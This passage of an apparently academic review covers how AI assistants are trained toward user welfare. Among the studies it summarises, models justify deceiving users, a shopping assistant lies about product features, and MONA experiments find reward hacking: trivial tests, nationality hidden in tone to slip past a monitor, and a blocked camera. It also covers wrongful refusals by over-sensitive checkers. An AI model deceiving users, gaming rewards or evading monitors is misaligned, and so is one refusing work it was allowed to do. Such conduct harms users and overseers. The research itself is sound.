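The reply is more convincing as a warning against overriding users. Someone who has already seen a cardiologist and decided against further tests may want only the breathing exercises, and a system that keeps sending them back to the doctor replaces their priorities with its designers'. Appeals to welfare can also be an excuse. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out private reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by saying it was good for the user, and often endorsed deceiving the user for that purpose. This reasoning may not reflect how the models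 reached their answers, but it shows how easily a model can claim to serve users while manipulating them.

A score that counted only whether users saw a doctor would reward answers that exaggerated the danger. Answer B gives users the exercises they asked for, tells them plainly why seeing a doctor is worthwhile, and leaves the decision to them.

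## Objectives that score what happens after the conversation

An objective for user welfare has to score the difference an answer makes to the user's life. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, that difference is

$$W(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid x,\mathrm{do}(y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid x,\mathrm{do}(y_0)\right],$$

where $U$ is how well the user's life goes and $y_0$ is a baseline answer, which may be no answer at all. As in the ECG example, "do" marks an answer that the system chooses. Both expectations average over everyone who might send the same message. The welfare scores in the chest-tightness case are values of $W$ with no answer as the baseline.

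### The choices inside the formula

Other baselines give the three answers different scores.

| Baseline | A: exercises only | B: exercises and a check | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The reference model's average answer | −0.55 | +1.45 | +0.45 |
| A good doctor's answer, here B | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The ranking and the tilted distribution are the same in every row. The distribution doesn't change because subtracting one number from every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are renormalised. But the meaning of "harm" does change. A refusal that seems helpful compared with the reference model's average answer can seem like a failure compared with a good doctor's answer.

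The assistant must not be able to influence the baseline. If a developer scores the improvement in a user's mood from just after the first reply to the end of the conversation, an assistant could earn credit by alarming the user in that reply and calming them down afterwards.

The developer also has to decide whose welfare $U$ includes. Suppose the letter that wins an undeserved refund is worth +1 to the user and −1 to the shopkeeper. If the shopkeeper counts half as much as the user, the letter scores +0.5 and the system writes it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models on long-term well-being, proposes constraints on harm to others. A strict enough constraint would rule out the letter however much the user gained.

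The time at which the outcome is measured can matter as much as the choice of people. Ten minutes after the conversation, A may look better than B, because a user who has been breathing slowly feels calmer than one who is thinking about cardiologists. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long randomised study in which some people talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others talked to one that avoided it. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive right after a conversation with the relationship-seeking version, but this advantage shrank with repeated use, and their psychosocial health did not improve. A developer who scored each conversation as it ended would therefore prefer the relationship-seeking version, but would have no reason to prefer it if they scored after a month.

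Finally, someone has to judge the outcome. Users know whether they feel lonely, but they may never find out that breathing exercises delayed a diagnosis. A rating made after the consequences are known is called hindsight feedback.

### Ratings with the outcome in view

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turn hindsight feedback into a training method, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They divide events into a conversation and a later phase in which the user acts on it. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, $s$ the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ the utility that the user can expect from acting on $z$ in that world. A rater who judges immediately has to estimate the foresight value,

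$$V_{\text{fore}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right],$$

where $b$ stands for the user's beliefs about the world. The hindsight value replaces those beliefs with a simulator's beliefs $P$:

$$V_{\text{hind}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

The assistant's words affect $z$ and therefore $b$. They can't affect $P$ if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

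Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant admits that none qualifies, the shopper buys nothing, and the value is 0 in both foresight and hindsight. If it claims that one does, the shopper becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value is then $0.9-0.1=+0.8$ and the hindsight value is −1, so the lie scores higher than the truth under immediate ratings and lower under hindsight ratings.

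Real outcomes would be better evidence than simulated ones, but a developer can't let thousands of people ignore heart problems to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the user's decision and its results. They argue that the simulator's mistakes are tolerable because the assistant cannot create them by choosing its words. But existing mistakes can still raise the assistant's score. If the simulator wrongly predicts that breathing exercises cure heart problems, training will favour A. Simulation removes a reason to mislead the rater, but a simulator trained only on text can't supply facts about consequences that are missing from that text.

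The separation is also less complete in practice than in the formula, because the rater sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome and may still rate an assistant slightly higher for being charming.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the assistant saw the price and eight features of three options, with some features unspecified. The user could not see the features and had to ask. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the assistants, played the user, judged the service and simulated the outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. They defined true utility as 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement. If it met the requirement, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who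 paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.67.

Training Llama-2-7B for shopping with reinforcement learning on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction almost to its maximum but lowered true utility to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings brought true utility to +0.18. Utility still reached +0.12 when the small assistant model served as its own simulator, which suggests that a rough simulation can be enough in this setting. Training on immediate ratings also lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while training on hindsight ratings raised it.

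Training on hindsight ratings from the shopping task also improved accuracy on tests of hallucination. A Llama-3-8B model's average accuracy on four such tests was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings from the shopping task, and 0.50 after training on the hindsight ratings.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of Llama-3-8B in the shopping task. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. All participants rated the service right away, and again after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

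| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. Approval seems to be a better guide to welfare when the assistant isn't misleading users.

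This is the most direct evidence that scoring outcomes can beat scoring approval, but it comes from an easy case. Training used simulated users. In the study, participants didn't spend their own money, the researchers assigned their requirements, and the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set. A single fact determined whether the purchase was good, and participants learned it right after deciding. Those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so the second rating would not have penalized an assistant for talking someone out of a suitable purchase. Liang and colleagues (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need other forms of simulation.

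Medical advice can carry a small risk of severe harm, which is mostly not a problem in shopping. In the version of the chest case where A leaves 95% of users one point better off and the other 5% 39 points worse off, B leaves everyone one point better off. If the rater sees one simulated user for each answer, the outcomes tie in 95% of comparisons and the rater picks at random, so B wins only 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model turns this into a score gap of 0.1, although the true gap is two points. This is the luck problem again, but it is easier to avoid in a simulation than in real life, because the simulator can run a thousand users and show the rater the average.

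How far ahead the simulation must run depends on how much the future counts. Liang and colleagues multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one. They prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\left(r_{\max}-r_{\min}\right)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. Suppose each step is a day, daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The most a life can score is then 100. Stopping after 30 days could distort the comparison by up to 73 points, and stopping after a year by up to 2.5. But the year looks sufficient largely because this discount factor gives an injury a year from now about a fortieth of the weight of the same injury today. Few people would accept that from a doctor. The theorem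 also takes the simulated events as given, so it puts no limit on the damage from a simulator that is wrong about medicine.

### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate the rest of the conversation instead of its aftermath. Their target is the habit of answering a vague request at once when a question would have served the user better. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the assistant's next message, $f$ the turns that might follow and $g$ the user's goal, the multiturn-aware reward is

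$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\right].$$

The function $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. It adds a measure of task success to another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into tokens. The first response supplies a complete program, but the program also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The second response asks about these choices before writing any code. A model that judged the helpfulness of each message preferred the first response. A measure of correctness alone gave both responses zero, because the first program was wrong and the second response didn't contain one. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the second response scored much higher because its question led to a program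 that worked.

A question about chest tightness, such as "Does it get worse when you climb stairs?", could gain value in the same way. It helps only through the reply, which can show how soon the user needs a medical check.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write code and solve mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. They compared it with the same model given only a prompt to ask clarifying questions. On code and mathematics, their best version raised the share of working programs from 11.0% to 13.0% and the share of correct solutions from 12.5% to 16.5%, which are small gains on low scores. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Those using the trained model finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original model, and 56.9% of them rated their document in the top quality band, compared with 39.3% of those using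 the original.

The model also asked for clarification more often on a test of ambiguous questions it had not trained on, doing so for 53% of them, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

This reward accounts for effects beyond the next message, but only until the conversation ends. The simulated user also has a fixed goal with a reference solution, such as a finished article, while someone asking whether to leave a marriage has neither. In the writing study, participants judged their documents at the end of the session, so the study did not measure later results, such as whether a personal statement got its writer admitted.

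### Following users for weeks or months

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Approval could remain the objective for coding or summarising, where success is visible at once. For personal advice, developers would follow up after the conversation to measure outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards the user's own goals. Follow-up surveys could use existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, first to evaluate models and later, once researchers had validated the surveys, to train them.

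In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any given evening. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no score for a single reply would register this. They propose signals at three levels of cost:

- The cheapest signals are features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict better lives.
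- A more expensive option is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation.
- The most expensive is to compare whole histories and prefer those that ended in greater clarity or less regret.

Regret is also a flawed measure. Most people who follow answer B will learn that their heart is fine, and some will regret the lost afternoon, even though going was right given what they knew. Most people who follow answer A will never learn that they took a risk, so they won't regret it.

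The first practical obstacle is delay. It may take years to find out whether career advice was good, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, want researchers to model how repeated use changes people's behaviour, so that developers can detect problems as they emerge and use the results in training.

A model that predicts outcomes could supply a score sooner. Anderson and colleagues mention a safe way to use such a model, called potential-based shaping. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the predicted outcome at stage $s$ of a conversation. After each turn, the developer adds the change in the prediction,

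$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

to the reward, where $s'$ is the next stage. Over a whole conversation, the changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. If the developer sets the last prediction to zero when the real outcome arrives, this sum is the same for every conversation with the same start. The extra reward speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But that guarantee requires the real outcome to arrive eventually. A developer who lets the prediction replace the outcome gives the assistant a reason to write replies that merely look promising, which is the weakness of foresight in another form.

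The next obstacle is credit assignment, the problem of working out which answers caused an outcome. If a user who had sixty conversations in March is lonelier in April, the follow-up score does not show which conversations contributed, if any did. The effect of any one way of answering is also small compared with the differences between people. Suppose follow-up scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one way of answering raises them by 0.1. A trial would need about 6,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.01, it would need about 630,000. A thumbs-up, by contrast, arrives within seconds and refers to one reply, which largely explains why developers train on it.

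Confounding can make the better answer look worse. Suppose half of the people with chest tightness are at high risk. Their later health averages 4 points after answer A and 6 after answer B, which recommends a medical check, while low-risk people average 8 after either answer. If the assistant recognises many of the high-risk users and gives B to 90% of them but to only 10% of the others, average health is 6.2 after B and 7.6 after A. The medical check then appears to make people worse off, even though giving everyone B instead of A would raise the overall average by one point.

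Assigning answers at random would remove this error and let a developer measure the second expectation in $W$. The trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* used random assignment to test an app called Flourish at three American institutions. But a developer who suspects that A is dangerous can't ethically give it to people at random. Randomisation therefore works best when experts don't know which answer is better, unlike in the chest case.

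Following users also requires keeping a record that links what they said in private to how their lives went. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and that it should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They point out that engagement and retention scores already shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. But they also propose a well-being mode that would detect lost sleep, growing distress or dependence on the assistant across conversations, which requires it to remember sensitive facts. If follow-up is voluntary, developers also learn only about the users who volunteer.

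Some people will object that any such mode is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing that users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This answers the complaint about coercion fairly well, but a person who most needs a challenge may pick the concierge. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices.

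### Whether to reward outcomes at all

Some researchers who care about consequences would train on predictions of them rather than on what actually happens. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes the plan behind his early work on human feedback at OpenAI. Humans, perhaps with help from AI systems, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the model to produce the actions that score well. Christiano says that evaluating consequences is hard and that simple versions of the plan may fail. The plan relies on foresight, the kind of judgement that Liang and colleagues found an assistant could distort.

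Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) defend foresight on safety grounds in *MONA*. They worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. When reward depends on eventual outcomes, a system can learn a plan of several steps that each look harmless to the people checking them. A simple example would be alarming a user in one reply to earn reward for calming them in the next.

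In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose each action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ so as to maximise the sum of the present reward and all expected later ones. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with what comes later. The system can still take actions that help later, but only ones the overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement.

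They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It then wrote a program that passed them without solving the problem. This model got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

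In the second, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used its rewrite to accept or reject each one. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, this model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor probably did not cause the hiding, because the model also hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

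The third setting was a small grid in which a simple agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon worked without reward hacking.

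In another loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewrite to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking an overseer whether the rewrite looked useful. The model under training soon learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to discriminate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a concrete way in which hindsight feedback can fail. Reward hacking also occurs outside such toy settings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on an attack that the company's own models carried out in July 2026, describes it as a common problem in training and evaluations.

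The loan result is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that hindsight made the shopping assistant worse. A better way of reaching the loan outcomes was bound to be harmful because those outcomes rewarded discrimination, whereas the shopping outcomes were close to what users wanted. The two groups also address different failures. An assistant can tell a single reassuring lie without planning ahead, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot prevent this kind of flattery. They developed the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and they don't recommend it for current ones. They also expect systems trained with it to miss some good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen.

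The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the measure of outcomes. If $U$ really captured welfare, a plan that raised it would be welcome even if nobody could understand how the plan worked. In practice, the measure might be a questionnaire four weeks later, and an assistant could raise the average score by discouraging unhappy users from filling it in, or by teaching people to expect less of their lives. The more freely a system can plan, the more ways it can find to raise the score without improving welfare.

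In the chest case, foresight also removes the noise that makes single outcomes misleading. A cardiologist who considers everyone who might send the message will rate A as dangerous on average, even though most users who follow it will be fine. But this works only if the cardiologist is right about the risks.

Developers could try to combine the strengths by using outcomes to correct the overseers rather than to reward each answer. If follow-up research showed that half the people who receive B never see a doctor, overseers could start to favour answers that make an appointment easier. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to draw on prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it does not depend on the actual results of the system's own actions. Studies of advice in general would meet this condition more clearly than studies of one assistant's users. The arrangement would protect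 users less if overseers began approving whatever had scored well before without understanding why. None of the studies described here tested it on advice about people's lives.

### What developers say they train for

Developers now state long-term well-being as an aim, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. But a developer can train a model to follow a principle about flourishing by having evaluators judge whether its answers fit the principle, which is foresighted approval under a written standard. This method doesn't require anyone to find out how users fared, so the constitution's role in training doesn't establish that Claude's reward depends on such follow-up.

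The reward signals that OpenAI listed after the GPT-4o update can all be scored without waiting for a user's life to change.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want providers to repeat the same well-being evaluations after every major update and publish whether the model has become more likely to agree with users or to withhold support.

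## Costs to reliability and helpfulness

Adding a welfare score to the training objective, or an approval score in its place, changes more than the advice users get. The model may express too much or too little confidence in its answers, make different factual mistakes, or refuse people who needed no protection. A perfect measure of welfare would count these effects when they hurt users, but real measures miss many of them, so developers have to track them separately.

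### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The next-token loss pushes token probabilities toward calibration, since the loss is lowest when each token's probability matches how often that token comes next in the training text, given the preceding context.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why even a model that never reaches this minimum tends towards calibration. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives them a total probability of $p_\theta(\mathcal{S})$, and their actual share of the data is $q(\mathcal{S})$. If we multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor $b$ and renormalise, the loss changes by

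$$-q(\mathcal{S})\log b+\log\left(1+(b-1)\,p_\theta(\mathcal{S})\right).$$

At $b=1$, the slope of this expression is $p_\theta(\mathcal{S})-q(\mathcal{S})$. Unless the two terms are equal, a small change in $b$ lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change will tend to make them equal. This is a weak form of calibration because it covers only one threshold.

Reward training doesn't encourage calibration. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model that is 70% sure of one answer and 30% sure of another gets the highest expected score by always giving the first. With $\beta=0.1$ in the combined objective, training raises the first answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.99, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. In an early example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model was well calibrated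 on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. As a model learned to write code that passed more tests, its next-token loss on held-out examples rose far above its starting level. The paper calls this a loss of calibration, but the loss measures how well the model fits existing text, and a worse fit need not hurt users. In the chest-tightness case, users were much better off with the model that gave answer B (exercises and a medical check) 90% of the time, even though its loss was three times that of the model that copied people's habits.

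Users see stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", more often than token probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen base model to answer questions and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

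| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was inaccurate, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee that a model can describe its uncertainty in words. Rewarding only correctness reduced the calibration error on the trained task, probably because an overconfident model became right more often, but increased it on the other tasks. Even on the trained task, the resulting model's stated confidence didn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

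The repair adds one term to the reward. Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\hat p$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$a-(\hat p-a)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $\hat p$, the average reward is $p^2-(\hat p-p)^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest $p$ and stating $\hat p=p$. An answer that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

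With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, a guess with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model could raise its score by giving wrong answers deliberately.

Damani and colleagues could use this reward because they had an answer key. There is no answer key for advice about users' lives, though some narrower forecasts are easier to check, such as the chance that a user's chest tightness comes from the heart.

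### Confident errors

A model with calibrated probabilities can still state falsehoods confidently. Suppose a user asks a base model for the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in the training text. Text that answers such questions usually gives a date, so the model spreads its probability over 365 dates and writes one of them. The user sees a single date that is almost certainly wrong, without the probabilities that showed the model's uncertainty.

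Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated base models must hallucinate at some rate on facts that follow no pattern. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound predicts no errors for them. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

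The wider argument turns a language model into a classifier that calls a text valid if its probability is above a threshold. The researchers consider a test of equal numbers of valid texts and random errors. The base model's own error rate is then at least

$$2\,e_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\left|p_\theta(\mathcal{S})-q(\mathcal{S})\right|,$$

where $e_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and the last term is the calibration gap. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. If the facts follow no pattern, the classifier does little better than chance, and a model with a small calibration gap must often be wrong.

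A model that avoids these errors must therefore have a large calibration gap, because it says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) accepts that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. So some of the calibration that later training removes is worth losing.

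Later training doesn't remove enough of these errors, partly because most tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess that might be right is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26%, and abstained on the rest. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if right answers earned a point and wrong answers lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

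In general, if a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses $L$, answering pays only when the model's confidence is above

$$\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

In the version of the chest case where answer A (exercises only) makes users who have a heart problem 39 points worse off, $L$ is 39 and the threshold is 97.5%, so a model that is 95% sure the cause is stress should not simply reassure the user. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but call this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. A welfare objective has to estimate those harms despite this difficulty.

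They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question instead. In 2026, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who selected for accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated the scoring, checking against a second answer raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the prompt told the models never to abstain, and the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

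However, telling a model the stakes did not make it cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Warmth and accuracy

Developers who want a model to care for users may start by making it sound caring. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured the effects of doing this. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

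The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap changed when the researchers added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
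|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. They are also averages, and the study's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher. A message such as "I've been so low lately, and I'm sure this tightness is just stress" may combine the worst conditions. In a similar example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models correctly reject the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response".

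Fine-tuning itself did not cause the decline in reliability. Models fine-tuned on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, concise style, had error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), used this control on two models, and the published study added GPT-4o. Warm replies were shorter, but their length explained little of the decline. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without fine-tuning, had smaller and less consistent effects.

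This training used only demonstrations, without rater approval. The character account suggests that because warm people often soften unwelcome truths, a model that learns to write like a warm person may predict that this person would avoid contradicting the user. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but did not test this.

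The study may overstate the problem for commercial assistants, which go through more elaborate training. It also used questions with clear answers, while many users want advice on questions that don't have them. Still, the results show that a caring tone is not evidence of a welfare objective, and that the two can conflict. Answer B can also be warm, as long as it still includes the advice to see a doctor.

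### Interventions that go to the wrong people

A system that protects users has to decide when to intervene, whether by refusing, warning or changing the subject. Because serious risk is rare, even an accurate checker will mostly flag people who are fine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages come from people at risk, and that a checker catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It makes 90 right interventions and 495 wrong ones. If a right intervention is worth 10 points, the checker does more good than harm only if a wrong one costs less than

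$$\frac{90\times10}{495}\approx1.8.$$

The break-even loss from a wrong intervention depends heavily on how common the risk is. About one in 300 of the Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At that rate, the same checker would make 30 right interventions and 498 wrong ones, and each wrong one could lose at most 0.6 points for the checker to break even.

A checker's setting can pass this test without being the best one. Suppose a stricter setting requires more evidence before it flags a message, so it catches 80% of those at risk and flags 1% of the rest.

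| Setting | Right | Missed | Wrong | Net value if a wrong intervention costs 1 | Net value if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 495 | +405 | +850 |
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 99 | +701 | +790 |

Switching from the strict setting to the sensitive one helps 10 more people and interrupts 396 more. The switch is worthwhile only if a wrong intervention does less than about 0.25 points of harm, well below the break-even level of 1.8.

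A wrong refusal deprives the user of the whole answer, a loss of a full point in the chest case. If an otherwise complete answer includes a sentence recommending a check, a healthy user might lose a tenth of a point. Milder interventions therefore justify a more sensitive checker, which is a strong argument for answering as far as is safe instead of refusing.

Averages also hide which users are affected. If the checker reacts to certain words, it may flag the same nurse every time she asks about overdoses, or the same novelist every time he researches a poisoning, rather than a random 5% of users. Desire theorists can count this as a harm in itself, because these users want the assistant to trust them with the decision. Some users may also learn to leave out facts that trigger a warning, which would make the next answer worse. For example, a user who expects a lecture about seeing a doctor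 might ask for breathing exercises without mentioning their chest tightness.

### Limits in place of fixed weights

A developer could combine welfare, accuracy and helpfulness in a sum with fixed weights, but very different systems can have the same total. If each wrong intervention subtracts one point, a checker that makes 50 right interventions and 95 wrong ones has a net value of +405. The sensitive setting has the same value but misses 10 people at risk, while this checker misses 50. A developer who sees only the total cannot tell the two apart, and a large enough gain in one measure can hide any loss in another.

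The alternative is to set limits on the costs. Let $e(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer contains a serious error and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x,y)$ be 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0 otherwise. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[W]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[e]\le\tau_e,\quad\mathbb{E}[f]\le\tau_f.$$

Under mild conditions, this has the same solution as an ordinary combined objective with the score

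$$W-\lambda e-\mu f,$$

provided the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have the right values. The developer raises a multiplier while the system exceeds the corresponding limit and lowers it when there is room to spare, but never below zero. The developer therefore chooses the limits $\tau_e$ and $\tau_f$, and the weights follow from them.

Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness (the reward) and another to score harm (the cost), then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to run-time evaluation, scoring each answer by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost.

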